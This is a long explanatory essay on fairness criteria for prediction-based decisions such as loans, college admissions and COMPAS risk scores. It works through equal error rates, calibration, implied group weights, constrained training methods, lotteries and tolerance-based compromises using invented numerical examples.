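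In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, whatever their group. This principle covers both comparisons. A poster on the theory, *Fair equality of chances*, derives the statistical measures from it. If the true outcome justifies a difference and the decision is the thing of value, the principle gives equalized odds. Applied only to people whose true outcome is positive (Y = 1), it gives equal opportunity. If the decision justifies a difference and the true outcome is the thing of value, it gives equal predictive value, so people who received the same decision are equally likely to turn out positive in every group.

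The argument for equal false negative rates depends on the claim that whether someone would repay a loan determines whether they are entitled to it. This is plausible, since a lender uses scores only because it cannot observe repayment in advance. But nobody can act on an entitlement they cannot see. A loan officer with two identical files, for example, cannot tell which applicant would repay.

The phrase "the same chance" is also a problem. Sune Holm argued that measures such as equal error rates apply the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness, which concerns how to satisfy people's competing claims to a good. Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Broome's principle in this context requires equal chances for individuals, which equal group rates do not provide. The loan table supports their reply. Suppose the lender lowers group B's false negative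 rate to 25 percent. A creditworthy member of group A with a score of 0.9 then has no risk of refusal, while one with a score of 0.6 is certain to be refused. In group B, a creditworthy person with a score of 0.6 has a 31 percent risk. The 25 percent figure is the risk for a creditworthy person picked at random from either group, and few real applicants face that risk.

The philosopher David Gray Grant defends a revised version of equalized odds on different grounds, as a requirement of procedural fairness. His version concerns the objective chances that a procedure gives to qualified and unqualified people, so error rates that differ by luck in one sample would not make a procedure unfair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument, disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. For example, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts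 failure to repay a loan, so a reliable borrower who lives in one has trouble showing that they differ from their neighbours. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness".

Half of group B's creditworthy members are in this position in the loan table, even though the score is calibrated. A defender of the single threshold can accept that this is bad luck, or even an injustice, without accepting that the lender is responsible for correcting it. Grant holds that a procedure that passes the disadvantage on is itself unfair.

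Even if Grant is correct, the constraint covers only one kind of opportunity. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish fair contests at decision points from fair life chances over a lifetime. A lender with equal false negative rates may have held a fair contest among people who can repay, but that does nothing for people who cannot repay because they grew up poor.

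### Who should bear the uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues also defend the constraint as a way to move the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker. When a lender uses a single threshold, much of this burden falls on creditworthy people whom the lender cannot tell apart from defaulters, and who are more common in some groups than in others. The lender can reduce the uncertainty by collecting better data, but applicants can do little about it.

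The burden moves in this way only if the lender meets the constraint by accepting more people from the badly served group. In the loan table, the lender does this when a default costs two units, and bears the extra defaults itself. When a default costs four units, the lender instead refuses 180 creditworthy people in group A, who carry most of the burden.

The argument works better when the badly served group is small. Suppose group B has 200 members instead of 1,000, with the same mix of scores, and a default costs four units. Lending to 45 more people in group B now costs the lender 45 units, while refusing 200 people in group A would still cost 100. Lowering the standard for group B is therefore cheaper than turning away good customers from group A.

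The same example shows how the constraint changes the lender's incentives. In the smaller group B, 65 people have a score of 0.6, and 39 of them would repay. Rent records might show the lender which 39. Without the constraint, buying these records would save the lender 39 units, since it could lend to all of them safely. With the constraint, they would save about 77 units, because the lender is already lending to some of these people blindly and losing money on the defaults. (To keep the rates exactly equal, it would then have to refuse about 13 people in group B with a score of 0.9, which is a strange consequence of requiring exact equality.)

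Hardt and his co-authors argue that a company that only maximises profit may find that a small group isn't worth the effort of predicting well, and the group's qualified members then suffer. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions reduce the company's profit. The incentive to predict well is stronger still under equalized odds, because bad predictions for one small group limit the decisions the company can make about everyone else, so the loss does not shrink with the size of the group.

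Hardt and colleagues base this argument about companies' responses on reasoning about costs, not on observations of real lenders. A lender might find it cheaper to stop serving an area than to buy better data. Still, a constraint that becomes easier to satisfy as predictions improve at least gives companies some reason to improve them. Demographic parity lacks this property, since perfect predictions can violate it.

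According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. This view would require the lender to buy the rent records, but not to refuse anyone in group A or make the rates exactly equal.

### What to believe and what to do

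Defenders of COMPAS stressed that a given score meant about the same for black and white defendants. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, replies that this is relevant to what a judge should believe about a defendant. But fairness, she argues, usually concerns how people are treated, which also depends on what is at stake if the belief is wrong.

Hellman describes a doctor who thought it very unlikely that a bat had given a baby rabies, but still recommended the injections because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the verdicts should differ because convicting an innocent person is much worse than wrongly making someone pay damages.

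Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, also doubts that fairness is only a matter of calibration, since people do not usually consider an uncalibrated judgement in ordinary hiring unfairly biased. By contrast, Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* argues that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness requires.

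Hellman's examples show that an accurate score does not settle what to do, but they do not refute the case for a single threshold, because someone minimising weighted errors would make both decisions the same way. The doctor uses a very low threshold because missing a case of rabies is so harmful, and the juror's threshold depends on how bad a wrongful conviction would be. Hellman needs another step to get from these examples to a comparison of groups.

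Hellman draws on the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A legal standard can be stated as a required level of confidence or as an acceptable ratio between the two kinds of error. If juries convicted black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, but required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants, everyone would recognise this as discrimination. Hellman argues that applying a different ratio of errors to each race is also discrimination.

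Hellman therefore compares the groups' ratios of false positive rate to false negative rate, not just their false negative rates. The two tests can give different results. In the loan table, the ratio is 0.86 in group A and 0.13 in group B. If the lender lowers group B's false negative rate to 25 percent, the groups' false negative rates match, which satisfies equal opportunity. But group B's ratio rises to 1.04, so the lender still doesn't meet Hellman's standard.

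Hellman also concedes that the ratio depends on both how the decision-maker weighs mistakes and how much evidence there is about the members of each group, so two groups judged by the same standard can have different ratios. A difference therefore suggests unfairness but does not establish it, and is a reason to look for the cause.

One possible cause is faulty data. Another is what Hellman calls compounding injustice, which can happen even when the data are accurate. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them makes no statistical mistake, but it treats them worse because someone else wronged them. A lender may do something similar to an applicant whose low score results from bad schools or past discrimination. Minimising weighted errors gives the lender no reason to treat such an applicant differently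 from anyone else with the same score.

Error rates alone cannot show what causes a gap between groups, as Hardt and colleagues demonstrated with two imaginary lenders. One takes a fair measure of financial behaviour and adds the applicant's group, or a substitute for it such as the language spoken at home, because this improves its predictions. The other uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. Equalising the error rates would stop the first lender from profiling applicants, but it would make the second start adjusting scores by group, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action. They constructed the two cases so that outcomes, group membership and scores have the same joint distribution in both, so anyone who sees only these data would have to judge both lenders alike. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a gap in error rates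 as a reason to investigate a lender, and do not accept equal rates as proof that a lender is fair.

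## How the constraint and the weighted sum are related

Minimising expected weighted error subject to equal false negative rates gives a rule that would also minimise expected weighted error without the constraint, if false negatives had one weight in group A and another in group B. These two weights are not chosen directly, but follow from the original weights, the sizes of the groups and the distribution of scores.

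### Two ways to close the same gap

Suppose a college is deciding whom to admit to a course. A positive is an applicant who would finish the course. A false negative is therefore a rejected applicant who would have finished, and a false positive is an admitted applicant who drops out. The numbers in this example are invented, and the scores are calibrated within each group.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would finish | Group B: applicants | Group B: would finish |
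|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 240 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

When the two errors have about the same weight, the threshold that minimises the weighted sum, β/(α + β), is close to 0.5, and the college admits everyone with a score of 0.6 or more. It refuses 120 of the 600 people in group A who would finish and 200 of the 400 in group B, so the false negative rates are 20 and 50 percent. It also admits 220 people in group A and 100 in group B who drop out.

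The college can bring both rates to 20 percent by admitting the 300 people in group B with a score of 0.4, of whom 120 would finish and 180 would drop out. Alternatively, it can bring both rates to 50 percent by refusing 300 randomly chosen people from the 400 in group A with a score of 0.6. Of those 300, 180 would have finished and 120 would have dropped out.

| Cost of a false negative (α) | Cost of a false positive (β) | Total cost, no constraint | Both rates at 20% | Both rates at 50% |
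|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 704 | 740 | 800 |
| 1 | 1 | 640 | 700 | 700 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 704 | 800 | 740 |

As in the loan example, the weights determine which way of meeting the constraint gives the lowest weighted error. Lowering group B's threshold is best if wrongly refusing someone is the worse error, and refusing more people in group A is best if admitting a dropout is worse.

The tie at equal weights occurs because lowering the shared rate adds as many dropouts as finishers. Anywhere between 50 and 20 percent, lowering the rate by one percentage point requires the college to admit six more finishers from group A and four more from group B. The extra people from group A have a score of 0.6, meaning 60 percent of them finish, so the six finishers come with four dropouts. The extra people from group B have a score of 0.4, so the four finishers come with six dropouts. Each point therefore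 adds ten finishers and ten dropouts, which lowers the weighted sum only if α is larger than β. The weights thus determine which group's decisions change to meet the constraint.

### Adding the constraint to the cost

The usual way to solve a minimisation problem with a constraint is to multiply the constraint by some number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and add it to the cost. The result is the Lagrangian. As before, w is a group's share of the population and π its base rate, now with a subscript for the group. The expected cost per person is

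w_A × [απ_A × FNR_A + β(1 − π_A) × FPR_A] + w_B × [απ_B × FNR_B + β(1 − π_B) × FPR_B],

and the Lagrangian adds λ(FNR_A − FNR_B) to it. The rate FNR_A now appears twice, once multiplied by w_Aαπ_A and once by λ. Taking out the factor w_Aπ_A combines the two terms into

w_Aπ_A × [α + λ/(w_Aπ_A)] × FNR_A.

The same step works for group B, with a minus sign. The Lagrangian is therefore an expected cost like the original one. The price of a false positive is still β, but a false negative has a different price in each group:

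α_A = α + λ/(w_Aπ_A) and α_B = α − λ/(w_Bπ_B).

α_A and α_B are the weights on false negatives that the constraint implies for groups A and B. For any λ, the rule that minimises the Lagrangian has a threshold of β/(α_A + β) in group A and β/(α_B + β) in group B, for the same reason that a single weight on false negatives gives a single threshold.

If a rule minimises the Lagrangian for some multiplier λ and also has equal false negative rates, it solves the constrained problem. The added term is zero for every rule with equal rates, so the Lagrangian of such a rule is just its weighted error. Another rule with equal rates and a lower weighted error would therefore have a lower Lagrangian, which is impossible because the first rule minimises it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that a suitable multiplier exists for a general class of group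 fairness constraints, whatever the weights on the errors, if the decision-maker may randomise decisions.

The multiplier λ can be negative because the equality combines two limits, one preventing group A's rate from exceeding group B's and the other preventing the reverse. Each limit has its own multiplier of zero or more, and λ is the difference between them. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) explains this for a closely related problem. In the college example, group B has the higher rate, so λ is negative, and a missed finisher has a weight above α in group B and below α in group A.

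The two price changes are linked. Weighted by the number of positives in each group, they cancel out:

w_Aπ_A × (α_A − α) + w_Bπ_B × (α_B − α) = λ − λ = 0.

The average weight over all positives therefore stays at α. If one group has few positives, its weight can be far from α while the other group's barely changes. For example, if group B had only 100 applicants, 40 of whom would finish, raising its weight by 0.15 would lower group A's by 0.01.

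Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gives formulas in which the extra term under that constraint is a fixed bonus for accepting anyone from the disadvantaged group, whatever their score. Under the equal-FNR constraint, the bonus is proportional to the score, because only applicants who would finish affect the false negative rate. Accepting an applicant from group B with a score of 0.2 therefore earns the college a quarter of the bonus for accepting one with a score of 0.8.

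### The prices in the college example

Suppose a false negative has a weight of 1.2 and a false positive has a weight of 1. The shares w × π are 0.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The college will admit people in group B with a score of 0.4 only if 1/(α_B + 1) is at most 0.4, so α_B, the false negative weight for group B, must be at least 1.5. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.5 lowers the false negative weight for group A from 1.2 to 1.0.

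The weights can move further apart without changing any decision, until they reach 2.0 in group B and 0.67 in group A. Group A's threshold is then 0.6, and raising it further would make the college start refusing people it should admit. So the constraint has the same effect as a weight of 1.5 to 2.0 in group B with a corresponding weight of 1.0 to 0.67 in group A.

These weights correspond to multipliers between −0.06 and −0.16. The size of the multiplier is the rate at which the cost per applicant changes when the gap changes slightly. Closing the gap of 30 percentage points raised the total cost by 36, or 0.018 for each of the 2,000 applicants, which gives a rate of 0.018/0.30 = 0.06. The cost would rise at a rate of 0.16 if the college went past equality and pushed group A's false negative rate above group B's.

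When a false negative has a weight of 1 and a false positive 1.2, only one pair of group-specific weights on false negatives makes the constrained solution also minimise the weighted sum. The college admits some people in group A with a score of 0.6 and refuses others, so their score must lie exactly on the threshold, where admitting and refusing give the same expected weighted error. This requires a false negative weight of 0.8 in group A, and hence 1.3 in group B. If both errors start with a weight of 1, the group weights are 0.67 and 1.5, and every shared false negative rate from 20 to 50 percent gives the same total weighted error.

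Setting α = β = 1 in the general formula gives the thresholds that Sharma and colleagues derived, except that their λ has the opposite sign. They also show that the search for λ is bounded. In the college example, once the weight on a false negative in group A falls to zero, the college has no reason to admit anyone from that group, so larger adjustments are pointless.

Critics of the constraint can object to the weights it implies. With weights of 1.0 and 1.5, the college acts as though wrongly refusing someone from group B were 1.5 times as bad as wrongly refusing someone from group A. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, recommend examining classifiers in this way. They prove that any decisions that minimise a classifier's loss are also the decisions a social planner with a fixed budget would make under some set of welfare weights on individuals. They suggest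 comparing these welfare weights with those that economists have inferred from public policies and surveys, and those that philosophers have defended.

A supporter of the constraint can reply that the weights do not reflect anyone's values. The college wanted equal false negative rates, and the weight in group B depends partly on how many people in group A applied, which does not affect how bad it is to be refused. This explains where the weights come from, but the college still admits an applicant from group B with a score of 0.4 and refuses one from group A with the same score.

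### Training a classifier with these prices

Once an engineer knows the error weights that the constraint implies, ordinary software can find the constrained classifier. Zeng and colleagues prove this for weights based on each group's threshold. A false positive gets a weight equal to the threshold, and a false negative gets one minus the threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 in group A and 0.4 in group B, the ratio of the false negative weight to the false positive weight is 1.0 in group A and 1.5 in group B, as in the college example.

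The engineer can also change the data instead of the training software. If a false negative in group B has a weight of 1.6 and a false positive has a weight of 1, including each positive example from group B 1.6 times on average has the same effect as the weighting. Zeng and colleagues worked out how many examples of each group and outcome to include so that a classifier trained only for accuracy on the new data is the best constrained classifier on the original data.

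A college that may not look at an applicant's group when deciding can still give wrongful refusals a different weight for each group during training, because the training data record each person's group. The weight for a new applicant then averages the two groups' weights in proportion to the probability that a finisher with the same application comes from each group. For example, if the weights are 0.9 in group A and 1.65 in group B, and a third of the finishers with a certain kind of application come from group B, the weight on wrongly refusing such an applicant is 1.15. The threshold therefore varies from one application to another, which is why Menon and Williamson describe the best rule as "instance-dependent".

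### Finding the prices by playing a game

With two groups and one good score, a simple search over λ is enough. The problem is harder when an engineer has thousands of raw features and must train a classifier and find the values of λ at the same time. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a two-player game. They call the method a reduction because it replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary problems in which each training example has its own penalties.

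One player chooses a classifier to make the Lagrangian small, and the other chooses the multipliers, which set the weights on errors, to make it large. In each round, the second player raises the multiplier on any limit that the latest classifier broke, by more if the violation was large. The first player then trains a new classifier with the new weights. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by switching from their average play so far. The algorithm keeps every classifier and picks one at random to decide about each applicant.

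In the college example with α = 1.2 and β = 1, the weight on a false negative starts at 1.2 in both groups, and the false negative rates are 20 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. The weight player gradually raises group B's weight and lowers group A's. No decision changes until group B's weight passes 1.5. The classifier player then admits group B's applicants with a score of 0.4, which makes both rates 20 percent, so the weight player has no reason to adjust the weights further. The early classifiers, which had unequal rates, make up less and less of the average as the rounds continue.

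Agarwal and colleagues proved that the game ends within

4ρ²B² × log(K + 1)/ν²

rounds. K is the number of limits, ρ is the most by which any single classifier can break one of them, and B is a cap that they place on the sum of the multipliers. Adding more groups hardly increases the bound, but halving ν makes it four times as large. The cap also has a cost, since the final gap may exceed its permitted size by up to (1 + 2ν)/B. A higher cap reduces this excess and needs more rounds.

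Limited data cause further errors. For most common families of classifier, the final error rate exceeds the best possible one by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples. The error in each group's false negative rate shrinks as one over the square root of the number of positives in that group, so a college with a million records from group A but only 40 finishers from group B would have a weak guarantee about the gap. The proof also assumes that the software always finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in its family, and engineers can rarely be sure that it does.

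Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS data and the records of 20,649 law students. The constraints were demographic parity and equalized odds. The method generally matched or outperformed earlier ones. Adjusting the thresholds after training, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, also removed the gaps between groups but sometimes left a higher error rate.

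With only two groups, the engineer can find a classifier without using the game. Since the weighted changes to the false negative penalties cancel out, choosing one group's penalty fixes the other's. The engineer can try a range of penalties for group B, train one classifier for each, and keep the one with the best combination of weighted error and gap in false negative rates. With four groups, there are three penalties to choose, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

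Weights that equalise the false negative rates in the training data may not do so for new applicants. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) warns that a complex model can meet the constraint by fitting chance patterns in the training data, and should then be expected to miss it slightly on new data. The paper's solution is to give the two players different data. One fits the classifier to the training set, and the other sets the weights using only a separate validation set. Because there are only a few weights to set, the second player has little scope for overfitting. Cotter and colleagues proved that the guarantee on the constraint then no longer depends on the complexity of the model, and in their experiments the constraints held better on new data.

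### Why the best rule may need a lottery

The game goes differently when a false negative has a weight of 1 and a false positive has a weight of 1.2. The player who sets the weights lowers the weight on group A's false negatives until it drops below 0.8. The classifier with the lowest weighted error then switches from admitting all 400 people in group A with a score of 0.6 to refusing all of them. Group A's false negative rate jumps from 20 to 60 percent, while group B's stays at 50 percent. Group A now has the higher rate, so the player raises its weight again, and the classifier goes back to admitting the 400 people.

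Neither classifier has equal false negative rates, but a mixture of the two does. If the college uses the stricter one three times out of four, group A's average rate is 50 percent, the same as group B's. The weighted sum is 752 for the stricter classifier and 704 for the other, so it is 740 for the mixture, which matches the constrained solution in the table. Refusing 300 of the 400 people by lot is another way to carry out this mixture.

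Without lotteries, the lowest weighted sum the college could reach with equal false negative rates would be 800, with both groups' rates at 20 percent. A ban on lotteries would therefore raise the sum by 60 and give 300 people in group B a place.

Jiang and Dobriban allow mixtures of thresholds so that their software can also choose points between those that fixed thresholds give on the ROC curve. A decision-maker without a constraint never needs to mix thresholds.

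*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a more extreme example under demographic parity. Everyone in one group looks the same, and the other group contains two equally large types. Without randomization, the only rules that accept equal shares of both groups accept everyone or no one, and each is wrong half the time. A rule that accepts a random half of the uniform group and only the more promising type from the other is wrong three-eighths of the time.

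A continuous score needs no lottery, so *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) breaks ties by adding a small random amount to the estimated risks. If the college did this, the 400 applicants with a score of 0.6 would have slightly different scores, and a single threshold could separate 100 of them from the rest. Those 100 would still be chosen by lottery, but the lottery would take place before the decision. Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge the practical drawback that the same person may get a different answer if they apply again.

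The jump from 20 to 60 percent is also why an engineer cannot always replace the constraint with a fixed penalty. Suppose the engineer chooses λ in advance, adds the penalty to the weighted error and trains one classifier. A weight above 0.8 on false negatives in group A gives the group a false negative rate of 20 percent, and a weight just below 0.8 gives it a rate of 60 percent. At exactly 0.8, the two classifiers and all mixtures of them have the same penalised error, so minimising that error does not single out the mixture with equal rates.

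Training neural networks raises a similar problem even without tied scores. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes a non-convex problem in which no fixed penalty leads to the constrained solution. Adjusting the multiplier during training does lead to it, if the adjustment rule damps oscillations strongly enough. In one experiment, this method reached 84 percent accuracy while meeting the constraint, and the fixed penalty that came closest to the target reached 74 percent. Fixed penalties also require training a new model for each value tried.

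### The weighted sum of rates on the same applicants

Minimising the weighted sum of rates, α × FNR + β × FPR, in each group also makes a single false negative count differently between groups. With α = 1.2 and β = 1, the college's thresholds are 0.56 in group A and 0.36 in group B. It admits people with scores of 0.6 or more from group A and 0.4 or more from group B, so both false negative rates are 20 percent. The college therefore reaches the constrained solution without imposing the constraint.

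With weights of 1 on the false negative rate and 1.2 on the false positive rate, the thresholds are 0.64 for group A and 0.44 for group B. The college now refuses everyone in group A with a score of 0.6, and the false negative rates are 60 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. The expected cost is 752, compared with 740 when the rates are exactly equal.

The implied penalties for a false negative explain both results. With β held fixed, minimising the weighted sum multiplies the penalty by (1 − π)/π, which is two-thirds in group A and three-halves in group B. The weights 1.2 and 1 lead to penalties of 0.8 and 1.8, which fall within the ranges that equalise the rates. The weights 1 and 1.2 lead to penalties of 0.67 and 1.5, although 0.8 and 1.3 would be enough to close the gap. The correction depends only on the base rates, so it may be too large or too small for the actual gap.

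Menon and Williamson show that the gap in false negative rates is related to a weighted sum of error rates for a different prediction. Suppose someone knows which applicants would finish the course and guesses each finisher's group from the college's decision, choosing A for an admission and B for a refusal. Without the constraint, these guesses are wrong for 20 percent of the finishers in group A and 50 percent of those in group B. These rates average 35 percent, and the gap is 1 − 2 × 0.35, or 30 percentage points. When the false negative rates are equal, the average is 50 percent, and the decision is useless for guessing a finisher's group. The constrained problem is therefore to find decisions that predict who will finish but don't help predict which group a finisher belongs to.

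### When the applicants change

For any one set of applicants, a college could make the same decisions by imposing the constraint or by minimising weighted errors with the weights the constraint implies (using a lottery to break ties). If the applicants change, the two policies can lead to different decisions.

Suppose the college uses α = 1.2 and β = 1, and after some years applicants in group B have the same scores as those in group A. If the college applies these weights to everyone without the constraint, the gap in false negative rates falls from 30 percentage points to zero with no change of policy. Under the constraint, the false negative rates are equal before and after, and the implied value of α returns to 1.2 in both groups.

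A college that had written weights of 0.9 for group A and 1.65 for group B into its software would get a worse result. These weights equalised the false negative rates when the college chose them. With the same weights, it would now admit everyone in group B but still refuse people in group A with a score of 0.4, so the false negative rates would be 20 percent in group A and zero in group B.

If the scores of 100 of group B's original applicants instead fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the gap in false negative rates under common weights would widen to about 43 percentage points. The constraint would keep both groups' rates at about 21 percent, with implied weights of 0.67 in group A and about 2.04 in group B.

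A college with fixed weights can therefore tell applicants in advance how much weight it gives each kind of mistake, but not how large the gap between the groups' false negative rates will be. If it instead promises equal false negative rates, the weight it gives a mistake in each group depends on who applies, so it cannot announce those weights in advance.

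## Positions between the two

A college can object to a gap of 30 percentage points in false negative rates without requiring a gap of zero. It can limit the gap, equalise a mixture of the two error rates, cap the error rate of every group, or give one group's outcomes more weight in the total. Each compromise avoids some problem with exact equality, but each also requires somebody to choose a number.

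### A tolerance for the gap

The simplest compromise lets false negative rates differ by up to a tolerance, τ. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimising a weighted loss subject to such a limit. The proposal is reasonable, but the paper's formulas do not match it.

The paper's printed definition of the false negative rate is the probability that the classifier does not answer −1, given that the true label is not +1. Since these are the only two labels, this is the probability of answering +1 when the true label is −1, which is the false positive rate. The paper's cancer example, in which a false negative is a missed patient, shows that the usual false negative rate is intended.

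A larger problem is that Wu and colleagues begin with α × FNR + β × FPR, averaged by group size, but keep only the α × FNR term in their final objective. A classifier that labels everyone positive has a false negative rate of zero in every group, so it minimises that objective and satisfies the constraint at any tolerance. If a positive is a defendant who would reoffend, this classifier flags every defendant. The omission looks like a mistake, because the paper later describes accuracy as a weighted sum of both errors.

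A corrected version restores the missing term and uses expected cost. It minimises the sum, over all groups, of

w × [απ × FNR + β(1 − π) × FPR],

subject to |FNR_i − FNR_j| ≤ τ for every pair of groups i and j.

Wu and colleagues say that adjusting the tolerance τ allows a lower total loss and ensures that a solution exists. The tolerance does allow a lower loss, but a solution exists even when τ is zero, since classifying everyone as positive, or everyone as negative, gives every group the same false negative rate.

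*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best unconstrained rule remains the best if its gap is already within the tolerance τ. Otherwise, the best rule moves the groups' thresholds by the smallest amount that brings the gap down to τ. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) also allows a tolerance for equalized odds. It gives each group its own point under its ROC curve, limits the distance between the points, and solves the resulting linear program.

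In the college example, with a weight of 1.2 on a false negative (a refused applicant who would have finished) and 1 on a false positive, requiring equal false negative rates raised the weighted error total from 704 to 740. If the rates may differ by up to 5 percentage points, the college can use rates of 20 and 25 percent, for a total of 734. This avoids a sixth of the increase, while a sixth of the original gap between the rates remains.

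With continuous scores, a small tolerance would avoid proportionately more of the increase in weighted error. The first decisions to change concern applicants close to the threshold, for whom admission and refusal have almost the same expected weighted error, and later ones concern applicants further away. The increase therefore grows roughly with the square of the gap closed, and leaving the last 5 of 30 points open would avoid about 30 percent of the increase from closing the whole gap.

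Sampling error is another reason for a tolerance. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, point out that a classifier trained on a finite sample will almost never have exactly equal rates in the whole population. With 400 finishers in a group, a measured false negative rate of 20 percent has a standard error of 2 points. With 40, the standard error is more than 6 points, so an auditor could not tell whether the college had met a 5-point tolerance. A tolerance can also make different fairness criteria compatible. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports, from theory and experiments on five real datasets, that a small margin of error often leaves many models that satisfy three criteria at once, even when base rates differ.

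The method's weakness is that it gives no basis for choosing τ, the largest gap allowed. A gap of 5 points is minor between rates of 50 and 55 percent, but between 4 and 9 percent it means one group's deserving members are more than twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. Minimising cost will also produce a gap of the full τ whenever the constraint changes the result, and the group that had the higher rate will still have the higher rate.

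Wu and colleagues raise a version of this objection. If a bank wrongly refuses black applicants more often than white ones, a tolerance of 5 percent may leave black applicants at a disadvantage. Setting their rate of wrongful refusals 5 points below everyone else's would amount to affirmative action and invite legal challenges. But legal difficulties can arise before the gap is reversed, because reducing it at all usually requires thresholds that differ by race, or a model trained to have a similar effect.

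### Equalising a weighted sum of the two rates

When both errors harm the person concerned, equalising only one error rate seems arbitrary. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) study a requirement that a weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates, a × FPR + b × FNR, be the same in both groups, where the weights a and b may depend on a group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues also require the scores to stay calibrated within groups, because a judge who knows that a score of 0.6 means different things for black and white defendants has a reason to take race into account.

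Their rates describe scores, not yes-or-no decisions. The generalised false positive rate is the average score among true negatives, and the generalised false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among true positives. For a calibrated score, the two are linked by

generalised FNR = (1 − π)/π × generalised FPR.

The base rate therefore fixes the ratio between the two error rates, and a more informative score lowers both. If nobody can make the score more informative for the group with the higher weighted sum, the only way to equalise the sums is to make it less informative for the other group.

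Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information. For a randomly chosen share of the better-predicted group, the tool reports the group's base rate in place of the person's own score. The share is

(G₁ − G₂)/(G₀ − G₂),

where G₁ is the weighted sum in the worse-predicted group, G₂ is the sum in the better-predicted group, and G₀ is what the latter would be if everyone in that group received the base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and no other method that keeps them calibrated can do better.

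The college example shows how much harm this can do. The generalised false negative rates are 36 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B, and the generalised false positive rates are 54 and 33 percent. With equal weights, the sums are 0.90 and 0.83, so group B counts as the better-predicted group. To equalise the sums, the college must replace the scores of a randomly chosen 40 percent of group B's applicants with 0.4. It rejects applicants with that score, so some who had a score of 0.8 lose their places. Group B's false negative rate for actual decisions rises from 50 to 70 percent, while group A's stays at 20 percent.

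Equalising only the generalised false negative rates is impossible here. Even if the college gave everyone in group A the same score of 0.6, that group's rate would rise only to 40 percent, short of group B's 50. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to equalise generalised false positive rates for COMPAS, treating reoffending as positive. White defendants would have needed scores less informative than the base rate alone.

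Pleiss and colleagues had better results in their other two experiments. In census data, where a positive was a person earning more than $50,000, they could equalise the generalised false negative rates of women and men, but the gap in false positive rates grew. In data on heart disease, where a positive was a patient with a heart condition, they gave a missed case three times the weight of a false alarm. Middle-aged and older patients already had nearly equal weighted errors, so the tool had to withhold very little information. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to seek a relaxed version of both.

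This result matters most when the tool produces a score for somebody else to interpret. A college that makes the decisions itself can keep accurate, calibrated scores and apply a different threshold to each group, without withholding any information. Even then, a weighted sum has a weakness, because a low rate of one error can offset a high rate of the other. An applicant whom the college wrongly refuses gains nothing when it correctly refuses others in the same group who would drop out.

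### Ceilings and the worst-off group

Limits on a gap do not specify how large either rate may be. An alternative is to judge a classifier by how it treats the group it serves worst. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, choose the model that makes the highest group error rate as low as possible:

minimise the largest of ε₁, ..., ε_K,

where ε_k is the error rate in group k, counting both kinds of mistake. No group can fare worse under this rule than under the best rule with equal error rates. If equality gives every group an error rate of 38 percent, the minimax rule's highest rate is at most 38 percent, so all its other rates are too.

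Requiring equal error rates can make predictions much worse for every group, including those that began with the most errors. When Diana and colleagues predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, with groups defined by both race and sex, the minimax model had group error rates between about 29.5 and 32.5 percent. A model trained for equal error rates had rates of 38 to 39 percent in every group. These rates were measured on the training data, not on new defendants.

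Minimax does not work for the false negative rate alone, because saying yes to everyone reduces every group's rate to zero. Diana and colleagues therefore set a ceiling, γ, and minimise the overall error subject to

FNR_k ≤ γ for every group k.

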